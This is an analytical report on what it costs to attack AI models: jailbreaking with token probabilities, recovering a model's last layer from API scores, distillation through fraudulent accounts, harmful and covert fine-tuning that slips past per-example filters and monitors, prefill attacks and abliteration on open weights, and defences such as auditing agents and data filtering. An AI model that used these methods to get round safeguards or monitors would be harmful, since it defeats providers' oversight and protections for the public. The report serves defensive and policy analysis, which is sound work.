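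The judge used by Ehghaghi and colleagues probably overstated how often the refinement attack succeeded. It compared each reply with the rewritten request, so a rewrite that drifted to a harmless topic could still count as a success. In one of the paper's examples, the attack started with a question about downloading pirated files without getting caught and ended with a guide to sharing open-source software, which the judge marked unsafe.

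The absolute operation counts are also doubtful. Using the paper's formula and average text lengths, a single attempt on Qwen2.5-7B, including the judge's computation, should take about 30 trillion operations or more, but the reported total for the whole template attack is 23 trillion. The order of the three attacks is more believable, because the gradient attack's 128 extra runs per step require a lot of computation under any reasonable way of counting.

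None of these figures estimates the cost of attacking a commercial system. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested models with at most eight billion parameters, without external filters, and allowed ten attempts, which is very few for a search that improves gradually. Prompting may also become less effective against stronger targets, given the capability gap that Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues found. A search guided by probabilities doesn't need a capable attacking model, so its effectiveness might fall less.

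To isolate the effect of token probabilities, a test would run the same search on the same model with and without them. The comparisons above are between whole methods, and the successful search in Boreiko and colleagues' tests also used a fixed text template, which may account for part of its success. These comparisons give good reason to think probabilities help a lot against small models without filters, but they don't show whether the saving on a well-defended API is tenfold or a few per cent.

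### Recovering part of a model from its scores

Researchers have measured the value of probabilities more directly for attackers who want the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the API to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models and the exact width of three more.

Before a language model scores the next token, it has condensed the text so far into a list of *h* numbers. The length of this list, *h*, is the model's hidden dimension. The last layer is a table of weights, *W*, with *h* columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. It turns the list *g* into the scores *z*:

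*z* = *W* *g*.

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a hidden dimension of 4,096, so only 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 scores.

A small example shows why this reveals the hidden dimension. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, a hidden dimension of two, and a last layer with the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third score is then always the sum of the first two. An attacker who sees the scores (2, 3, 5), (1, 4, 5) and (6, 1, 7) can spot this pattern without seeing the weights and conclude that each set of three scores comes from only two numbers.

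The same reasoning works for a real model. Put the scores from many different prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*, and the lists behind them side by side as *H*. Then

*Q* = *W* *H*.

The rank of *Q*, its number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed *h*. Each new prompt raises it until it reaches *h*. Rounding errors make it hard to tell exactly where the rank stops growing, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the matrix. On five of six open models, their estimate was within one of the true dimension. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757.

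The same matrix also reveals the last layer, though not completely. For any invertible matrix *M*,

*W* *H* = (*W* *M*)(*M*⁻¹ *H*),

so a model with the last layer *W* *M* could produce exactly the same scores. The attacker therefore recovers *W* only up to an unknown *M*.

In early 2024, finding the hidden dimension of OpenAI's small model ada cost $1, and recovering its last layer cost $4. For the larger babbage, the same steps cost $2 and $12. Finding the dimension of one version of GPT-3.5 cost $200, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering its last layer would have cost about $2,000. For another version, finding the dimension cost $800, and the estimate for the last layer was $8,000.

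Those APIs returned the probabilities of only the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a setting known as logit bias. With both features, the attack needed a quarter of a query for each score it recovered. The attack still worked with logit bias alone, but the best method needed 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many. Carlini and colleagues estimated that having both features made the attack about ten times cheaper overall, so without probabilities the $200 attack would have cost around $2,000.

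For this money, the attacker gets only a small part of the model. The last layer of LLaMA 7B holds about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), or 2% of the model, and in the 65-billion-parameter version the share is only 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to other layers, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one.

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in ways that blocked the attack or made it more expensive. One of the paper's suggestions was to let customers use logit bias and probabilities separately but not in the same request. Removing logit bias would have stopped every published version of the attack, but researchers use it to keep a model's output in a fixed format or to imitate fine-tuning.

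Both companies have since gone further and withdrawn probabilities from newer models. This attack alone wouldn't justify such a broad withdrawal, though they may have had other reasons.

### Copying a model through its replies

Distillation, which trains a second model (the student) on the first model's replies, is a far more useful way to copy a model. The student has different weights but acquires some of the same skills. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling someone else's model through an API requires a great many replies.

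In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. In September, Anthropic reported a much larger campaign by Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

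| Company Anthropic named | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | over 151 million, from May to July |

These counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which says it traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms.

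The accounts in the February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges each. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. That is up to about 850 per account, so a typical account did more in a day than a typical February account did in its whole campaign. Providers find it harder to ban these accounts than those used for jailbreaks, because a request for help with data analysis looks innocent until the provider notices tens of thousands of near-copies from coordinated accounts.

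The bill is small for a company. If each exchange cost three cents, 16 million would cost $480,000. At the earlier hypothetical price of $20 per account, 24,000 accounts would cost another $480,000. The total of $960,000 is far more than the price of a jailbreak, but the copier gets a model it can run without anyone watching. Anthropic warns that such a copy is unlikely to have the original's safeguards.

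Richer outputs give an attacker who is copying a model more information per query. If a token has a 10% chance of coming next, an attacker who sees only text would need about 900 samples at that point to estimate the chance to within about one percentage point, while one query is enough with logit access. The attacker can also train the copy, called the student model, directly on these probabilities.

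The laboratories' statements in 2026 are mostly about reasoning, though. Many current models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often hide this text or show only a summary. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to obtain Claude's reasoning as well as its answers. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which gave it scores for training its own model without any token probabilities. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated September 30, OpenAI reported a similar attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, first seen in early July.

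O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI also trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, giving some the exact reasoning and others summaries. Those given the exact reasoning did better, even after a little further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

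More of that training may remove the advantage. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that, with further reinforcement learning, students trained on data easily available from current APIs improved as much as students trained on the full hidden reasoning. The two results are compatible if OpenAI's light training stopped before the students caught up. In that case, hiding the reasoning raises the copier's training costs but doesn't prevent the copying.

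Providers have become much better at hiding a model's reasoning. On OpenAI's internal test, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts are independent, that raises the average number needed for one success from about two to 500. Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggested distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

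A copier who gets fewer reasoning tokens can still collect the final answers as before. Even a 99% reduction may leave a lot, since 1% of a campaign like Alibaba's would be about 1.5 million exchanges, ten times DeepSeek's total.

Filters on dangerous topics may make the skills most useful for misuse harder to copy. A US official had accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such filters explain Kimi K3's uneven abilities. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing software exploits, compared with 76% for the leading American models with their external safeguards switched off. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for exploits, so a copier would collect few examples. This explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may have trained its model less on security for other reasons.

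### Which outputs are worth withholding

Blocking requests that combine logit bias with token probabilities is the easiest restriction to justify. It makes recovering the model's last layer about ten times as expensive, and honest customers can still use each feature separately. But the last layer is of little use to an attacker, so the restriction adds little safety.

Whether to withhold probabilities alone is less clear. They probably help an attacker most when a model has dangerous abilities and relies on trained refusals, and a provider has good reason to withhold them in that case. Withholding them protects very little when the model can't do much harm. For a strong model behind good filters, trusted access is a sensible compromise because it lets vetted researchers see the probabilities without showing them to every new account. A provider that hides probabilities should also check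 whether it reveals similar scores elsewhere, such as the training-loss values that some fine-tuning services show.

Withholding probabilities also makes safety testing more expensive. An outside tester who wants to know whether a repair has cut a jailbreak's success rate from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 needs the same 20,000 attempts per version as the attacker. Businesses also lose a simple warning sign. With probabilities, a program that sorts insurance claims can pass a claim to a person when the model's first choice was only slightly more likely than its second. Researchers can get every probability from an open-weight model, but they learn little from it about the particular closed model their readers use.

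The case for hiding exact reasoning is weaker than the providers' figures suggest. Hiding it makes extraction harder, but if Javaheri and colleagues are right, summaries and answers already contain enough for a determined copier. Customers also lose a way to supervise the model. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an automated system is doing. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and without it a harmful process can run longer before anyone stops it.

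The defences also block some honest customers' requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that customers may still have to pay for a blocked request. At that rate, a business that sends 10,000 requests a day could lose fewer than ten of them. Most customers can tolerate that, and a provider could reduce the burden by not charging for blocked requests. Giving verified customers the full reasoning for their own agents would restore more of what they lost, but a copier who passed the checks would get it too.

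## Whether a fine-tuning API gives away as much as open weights

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, whereas a jailbreak has to get past them each time. After paying for one training job, an attacker may only need to send the retrained copy a plainly worded request.

Suppose the fine-tuning job costs $50 and the retrained copy answers 90% of harmful requests at one cent per attempt. Each answer then costs about 1.1 cents on top of the $50. The script in the earlier example succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, so each answer cost $10. Fine-tuning is therefore cheaper in total for six or more answers.

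Training may also get a model to answer requests that repetition rarely succeeds with. With repetition alone, the hardest requests can take millions of attempts. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a progress report from FAR.AI, describes more than 30 versions of an attack on a 70-billion-parameter open model from DeepSeek. Even the test request that the model refused most often got an answer seven times.

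### What the attacks cost

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests and answers, for less than 20 cents. The model then gave answers graded as most harmful to 88.8% of their 330 test requests. Ten examples produced a rate of 50.0% on the open model Llama-2-7b-Chat. With 100 examples, the rates were 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama. Fine-tuning weakened the hosted model's safeguards at least as much as the downloaded model's, though the two models differed in more than the type of access.

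As far as the team knew, OpenAI's screening let all of this data through. The screening was stricter by the time Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) submitted openly harmful data for GPT-4 in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*. OpenAI's check flagged 99% of that data and rejected the job. A disguised version passed, and the retrained model complied with nearly every harmful request that used the same disguise. The model also lost some general ability, scoring about as well as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on a question-answering test.

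*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., July 2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune. A fine-tuning job on a closed model took 1.5 to 4 hours on average. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 took less than an hour, including ten minutes of an engineer's time. Three of the four OpenAI models checked kept their scores on a general knowledge test, while GPT-4.1 mini scored somewhat lower. The paper's harmfulness score measures how specific and convincing an answer is, not whether it is correct.

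In the cheapest recent attack, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues trained four OpenAI models on ten harmless examples each, for $0.10 to $1.70 (*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, April 2026). The models then gave harmful answers 55% to 82% of the time.

| Test | Model | Training data | Cost of training | Harmful answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | under $0.20 | 1.8%, then 88.8% |
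| Halawi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 20,000 harmless examples and 317 disguised harmful ones, plus refusals | about $555 (estimate) | 0.6%, then 99.4% |
| Murphy and colleagues | Closed models from three companies | 100 harmful examples, usually among harmless ones | about $50 per job | Score of 0.8 or more out of 1 after the strongest attacks |
| Yoon and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 10 harmless examples | about $1.70 | about 7%, then 70% |

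The $555 is the cost of training on 22.2 million tokens at $25 per million, the price Yoon and colleagues give for GPT-4o. The other price differences also come largely from the amount of data, so the table doesn't show a trend over time. The success rates come from different test sets and judges.

Honest customers can cause the same damage by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used set of ordinary instructions, its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Yoon and colleagues trained the open model Llama 3.1 8B to stop it from mistakenly refusing harmless requests. Mistaken refusals fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but harmful answers rose from 11% to 87%. A provider that wants to stop such training therefore can't rely on spotting bad intentions.

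During training, some services also report loss values, which measure the model's errors on the training data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that attackers can use these values as a graded signal to guide attacks on closed models.

These low prices aren't directly comparable with the hours that experts spend on a well-defended API, because the attackers weren't training the best-defended models. On a less well-defended API, fine-tuning may save little. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search cost about $58, roughly the same as one of the FAR.AI training jobs.

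### The limits of checking one example at a time

Providers commonly screen training examples one at a time, and screen the retrained model's conversations the same way. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue that such checks can't be enough, however accurate they become.

The argument assumes that providers allow some harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as translating or classifying it, and that models' replies vary slightly in wording for innocent reasons. An attacker can train a model to give this variation a hidden meaning. Every training example is then an acceptable request followed by a reply that the original model might have written, and the information lies in the pattern across many examples.

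A filter that checks one such example can't distinguish an attacker's copy from an honest customer's, so it has to accept both or reject both. Making the filter more sensitive doesn't help, because the example itself contains no evidence of an attack.

Davies and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 training examples, which OpenAI's service accepted. The retrained GPT-4o correctly answered 60 of 61 new multiple-choice questions on one prohibited subject and all 39 on another. A monitor that looked for policy violations in single conversations flagged almost none of them.

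The argument holds for any filter without memory, but each reply can hide only a little information. A choice among four meanings carries two bits, enough for a multiple-choice answer. If a page of instructions took 3,000 bits, the attacker would need 1,500 replies, and a provider that reviewed the account's history could notice 1,500 similar requests containing harmful text. The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions, and the researchers doubted that this was the most practical attack. But they found that an attacker could spread the pattern over more varied replies, which would make it harder to detect even across many replies.

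Checks on single conversations can still weaken cruder attacks. When Davies and colleagues added a monitor for suspicious behaviour, the share of correct answers from two attacks in the 2024 GPT-4 study fell from 62–100% to 16–34%. Their own attacks still scored 82–100%. A provider should keep these checks, but it also needs a check on the whole fine-tuning job.

### What the provider can still do

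Unlike a developer that has published its weights, the host of a fine-tuned model can inspect all of the customer's training data, test the model before the customer gets it, filter its conversations, check who the customer is and shut the model down. Researchers have measured the effectiveness of only some of these defences.

A provider can mix its own examples of proper refusals into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still about 13 times the rate before fine-tuning. Adding safety examples also doesn't stop a model from learning to refuse in ordinary conversations and comply in special ones. The GPT-4 that Halawi and colleagues retrained refused every harmful request in plain English.

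Screening fine-tuning data can help even when it misses some harmful examples, because attackers then have to dilute their harmful data. Google's Vertex AI service didn't screen for harmful data when Murphy and colleagues tested it, so they could compare diluted data with purely harmful data. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, purely harmful data raised the harmfulness score by about 50 percentage points more than diluted data did. The difference was only 10 to 20 points on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, so forcing attackers to dilute their data would protect that model much less.

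Providers also learn from published attacks. By April 2026, OpenAI consistently rejected an older attack that used harmless-looking data against its GPT-4.1 models, but not the newer one by Yoon and colleagues.

**Auditing the whole job.** Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent the fine-tuning dataset and the models from before and after training. The agent could read examples, question the models and run tests suited to what it found. With all its tools, it detected the attack in 56.2% of audits of malicious jobs, at a false alarm rate of 1%. A standard test of harmful requests detected only 19.4% at the same rate.

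The 56.2% detection rate is uncertain because the false alarm rate was measured on only 100 audits of five harmless models, so a 1% rate means one false alarm. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, detection with the full set of tools fell to 6.2%, although a smaller set of tools still caught 45.3%. Some of the false alarms were also partly right, because the auditor had found real weaknesses caused by harmless training.

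Even a 1% false alarm rate creates a lot of work when attackers are rare. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are malicious. The audit would catch 56 of the malicious jobs and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones. Only about one flagged job in 19 would be an attack, so the provider would need people to review the flags.

**Monitoring the model in use.** FAR.AI wrote in its progress report that a simple filter on replies would have stopped its early 2025 attacks on closed models. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, are more promising. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues used probes to detect more than 99% of harmful requests in one family of disguised attacks, including variants that the probes hadn't seen in training. False alarm rates ranged from low to moderate. The team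 didn't test the probes against Davies and colleagues' attack, so the result doesn't answer that paper's argument.

Identity checks and shutdowns have no comparable measurements, but a cost calculation shows why they matter. Suppose a training job costs *J*, an account costs *A* and the provider catches a share *d* of malicious jobs. If the attacker loses the account either at the audit or when the provider later discovers the misuse, a working model costs on average

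(*J* + *A*)/(1 − *d*).

The training cost per answer is this amount divided by the number of answers the attacker gets before the shutdown. Below are the results for a $50 job and a $20 account.

| Malicious jobs caught | Cost of a working model | Per answer, with shutdown after 1,000 answers | Per answer, with shutdown after 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 | $0.07 | $7 |
| 56.2% | $160 | $0.16 | $16 |
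| 99% | $7,000 | $7 | $700 |

An audit that catches about half the jobs only slightly more than doubles the price per answer. Shutting the model down after ten answers instead of 1,000 multiplies the price per answer by 100, regardless of how many jobs the audit catches. Raising the cost of an account from $20 to $2,000 multiplies the price per answer by about 29. The table also assumes that each job has an independent chance of passing the audit. In practice, an attacker whose data passes once may be able to submit it again from a new account, so the provider has to search old jobs for the same pattern each time it discovers an attack.

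Nobody can shut down an attacker's copy of an open-weight model, and the attacker can spread the cost of training over any number of answers. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating the release of any fine-tunable model as the release of an "evil twin" that will help with anything. That assumption is sensible when a developer tests what a model could do, but as a description of risk it leaves out the provider's ability to find and delete the evil twin.

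### Which models customers can fine-tune

Developers have mostly kept their strongest models out of public fine-tuning services. In April 2026, OpenAI listed only GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-4.1 for the kind of training that Yoon and colleagues tested. All four are much older than its current GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's service also now accepts jobs only from some existing customers.

In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found different policies at other companies. Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, a small, old model, through Amazon's Bedrock service. Google let customers fine-tune several Gemini models through Vertex AI, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model in the comparison. The institute recorded safety measures at both companies. In May 2026, the software company Tessl wrote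 that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini and Claude through these services.

Microsoft publishes more detail about its checks. In 2025, it said that its Azure cloud service automatically screens training data, then tests the retrained model in simulated conversations before the customer can deploy it. Customers pay nothing for a job that fails because of harmful data. This is fair to someone who made a mistake, but it also lets an attacker test the filter cheaply unless repeated failures lead to a ban.

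The requirements for customers are less strict. According to Microsoft's *Fine-tuning*, a guide to its Foundry platform, a customer needs an Azure subscription, which is free to create, and separate permissions to train a model and to deploy it. The customer's organisation assigns these permissions, so a bank can use them to control its employees, but Microsoft can't use them to check whether the bank is real.

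Limiting fine-tuning to trusted partners would go further by reducing the number of possible attackers, though someone could still get access through a partner's stolen account. When Halawi and colleagues published their attack on GPT-4, the public couldn't repeat it because OpenAI limited fine-tuning of that model to trusted commercial partners. The researchers recommended similar limits, together with monitoring, for models far more capable than the best open ones.

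Other companies fine-tune open-weight models for customers who lack the hardware or skill. These companies can run the same checks as Google or Microsoft, but a customer they reject can download the weights and train them elsewhere. The checks therefore can't raise an attacker's cost above that of fine-tuning the model independently. If a developer offers hosted fine-tuning before it publishes the weights, as Thinking Machines Lab proposes, the checks are more effective because rejected customers can't download the weights yet.

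### Testing one model under both regimes

The existing comparisons can't show how much protection hosting adds, because the hosted and open models were different. The 2023 experiments compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with another model that was open. Murphy and colleagues report that fine-tuning an open-weight model took about 15 minutes on Nvidia H100 processors, while jobs on the closed services took hours, but their open models had only eight billion parameters.

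The closest result comes from *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026). A fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 85.2% on harmful expert-level questions with Anthropic's classifiers switched on, while a version without safety training scored 89.4%. The classifiers alone therefore restored very little protection against that attack. The comparison leaves out account bans and human review, and the team developed its attack against the classifier it was trying to pass.

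A better test would give two equally skilled teams the same model, budget and working hours, with one team using a fine-tuning service and the other a download. The service would run its full defences, including identity checks and bans. The test would need to last weeks, since a provider may discover misuse only after a training job has passed its checks. Each team would report what it paid per accurate harmful answer, including failed jobs and lost accounts.

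The testers would then repeat the service half with one defence removed each time, to find out which defences raise the cost of an attack. They would also submit many ordinary customers' jobs and count how many the service wrongly rejected. A developer that already plans to publish a model's weights could run the service half before the release and the download half afterwards, so the test would give attackers nothing that the release wouldn't.

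## What it costs to remove safeguards from open weights

A company that hosts a fine-tuned model can delete it. But when the weights are public, someone has to remove the safeguards only once, and the modified model lasts as long as anybody keeps a copy.

### One payment for everyone

An attacker who uses a hosted model has to keep spending on failed requests, banned accounts and new jailbreaks. With open weights, a few dollars or hours of work are enough to stop the model from refusing. Spending more after that gets the attacker hardly any extra answers, because the remaining limits are how much the model knows and how well it can do the task.

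Suppose an attack costs *F* to develop, keeps working for *n* answers and costs *m* each time someone uses it. The average cost of an answer is then

*F*/*n* + *m*.

If a universal jailbreak for a hosted model costs $900 to develop and the provider fixes the weakness after 100 answers, the development cost is $9 per answer. If someone spends the same $900 removing the safeguards from a downloaded model, and people use copies of it for a million answers, the development cost is less than a tenth of a cent per answer. A provider can limit the number of answers by watching for misuse and fixing weaknesses, but the developer of an open model can't.

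People already share altered models on a large scale. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, can struggle to find and remove those that break its rules. Another method, called abliteration, removes refusals by editing the weights directly, without any training. *Guardrails Under Test* (CTC Sentinel, 2026), a commentary from West Point on terrorist misuse of AI, treats abliteration as a problem specific to open weights.

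Someone who downloads an altered copy doesn't have to remove the safeguards but has to trust a stranger's work. Casper and colleagues point out that when many people handle a model, any of them can add harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors. A careful attacker may therefore prefer to remove the safeguards themselves.

### How long an attack takes

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones. The institute has also seen less progress in defending open weights, even in academic work. Its comparison probably understates the difference, because it measures the time to the first working attack and doesn't account for any later repair.

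FAR.AI has published how long it took to attack one large open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine attacked it in three ways (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model had refused every harmful request the testers made in plain words.

| Attacker's time | Success rate | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 minutes | 100% | $38 |
| About 45 minutes | 99.6% | $113 |
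| About 150 minutes | 99.6% | $375 |

Ten times as much work did not increase success. The table compares three different attacks, so it isn't a true cost curve, but it is what one would expect if the curve flattens very early. The costs use the earlier hypothetical hourly rate for an expert. The testers thought none of the attacks needed advanced expertise, so the real cost could be much lower.

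The 15-minute attack was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an older DeepSeek model, and it worked without changes on the new one. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

All three attacks went through DeepSeek's official API, where the company could have blocked the old jailbreak but apparently hadn't. That is the provider's failure and has little to do with open weights. But the same text also works on downloaded copies, and someone with a copy would need no more time than these attacks took.

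FAR.AI's November test of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro gave a similar result. The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly, but with up to 99.4% when the user controlled part of its reply (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). A provider can decline to offer that control, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine has it. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports the same weakness in every open model tested, with larger models generally no safer.

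For some requests, an attacker doesn't need to remove a model's safeguards because they already allow the model to help. A joint US and British assessment published by NIST, the US standards agency, found that the safeguards of the earlier Kimi K3 allowed help with developing software exploits.

None of these attacks changed the weights. Retraining is worth the effort for an attacker who wants a model that answers plain requests from then on, or who wants to teach it something it doesn't know.

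### The computing bill

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as running it. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. The computation depends on these active parameters:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 32 billion active parameters and 10 million training tokens, this comes to about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A modern processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in 1.3 hours. The prices below assume an Nvidia H100 rents for $4 an hour.

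| Training tokens | Operations | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 | $5 |
| 300 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 40 | $160 |
| 6 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 800 | $3,200 |

Ten million tokens is plenty for removing refusals. It would cover 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, and some of the fine-tuning attacks described earlier used ten examples. The larger amounts matter when the attacker wants to add knowledge that the developer kept out of the model.

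The processors also have to hold the whole model, including the parameters that are inactive at a given moment. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* puts Inkling at about one trillion parameters, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs 13 of them, or 16 if they come in servers of eight. Renting 16 costs $64 an hour, and buying them would cost $400,000 at the earlier price of $25,000 each. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. That model would need 35 H100s, or five full servers, which would cost $160 an hour to rent.

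Smaller models are far easier to fit in GPU memory. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, which take up 138 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. That would just fit on two H100s, which rent for $8 an hour.

Training every weight in a model takes more memory than running it. A common set-up uses 16 bytes per parameter, so a model of Inkling's size would need 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 H100s costing a total of $800 an hour. Most attackers would instead train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged, which takes little more memory than running the model.

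The speed assumed in the table is also optimistic. Large mixture-of-experts models can be awkward to train, and an inexperienced attacker will waste some runs. If the processors work at a quarter of the assumed speed and the attacker needs five tries, the $160 job costs $3,200. A criminal group could easily afford that, although it is a lot of money for a curious teenager.

For the largest models, using the altered copy soon costs more than making it. Running it on sixteen processors for a ten-hour day costs $640, four times the $160 training run, though users can share a server and split the bill.

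### Tamper-resistant training

Developers want models that stay safe even when someone retrains them. One approach is to simulate such attacks during training and adjust the model until the attacks fail. Another is machine unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model.

Casper and colleagues found that these methods hold up much less well when outsiders test them than their inventors report. Papers on new defences often describe models that resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When outsiders attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

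Running 500 steps on the model with 32 billion active parameters costs $8 if each step uses about 30,000 tokens. Those 15 million tokens take two processor-hours.

Some attacks require no retraining. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that defences built to withstand fine-tuning could fail against these simpler methods because the harmful knowledge was still in the model. The paper proposes a further defence against them, which developers can combine with existing ones. It may well help, but the field's history is a good reason to wait for outside tests.

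Those tests are still hard to compare. Researchers measure an attacker's effort in steps, tokens, computation or working time, and a defence can look strong in one study because the testers chose a poor learning rate for the attack. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running the same set of attacks on many models. It also warns that developers often evaluate only the unmodified model, which makes its safeguards look better than they are.

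### Keeping knowledge out of the model

If the developer kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data, the attacker has to find suitable text and teach it to the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known test of this idea, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Recovering the lost performance took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or 305 million tokens, far more than any method applied after training had withstood. The filter used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

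Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated what this resistance costs an attacker. O'Brien's team used two Nvidia H200 processors for about 17 hours to complete four fine-tuning runs. One run therefore takes at most just under 10 processor-hours, or about $50. The formula above gives a similar figure, a little under nine processor-hours.

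Maiwald and colleagues then tested filtering on models that read protein sequences, which developers typically publish with open weights. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, and had almost no effect on their performance with other proteins.

Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 and cost $47 to $79. The model's original training took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations by the same formula, so fine-tuning needed at most 0.4% as much computation. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with the performance they regained.

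Recovery took more computation in larger models. It required at most 0.44 × 10¹⁸ operations at 150 million parameters and at least 14 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion, so a model 20 times as large needed at least 30 times as much computation. This trend is good for developers, but the cost starts at only a dollar or two.

These prices apply only if the attacker already has the right data. Public databases hold plenty of protein sequences, but good text on a dangerous speciality may be hard to find and harder for a novice to judge. Paying a specialist $150 an hour for 80 hours to collect and check it would add $12,000 to the $50 spent on computation. Nobody knows yet how serious this obstacle is, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. It also lasts only until someone shares the data or the retrained model.

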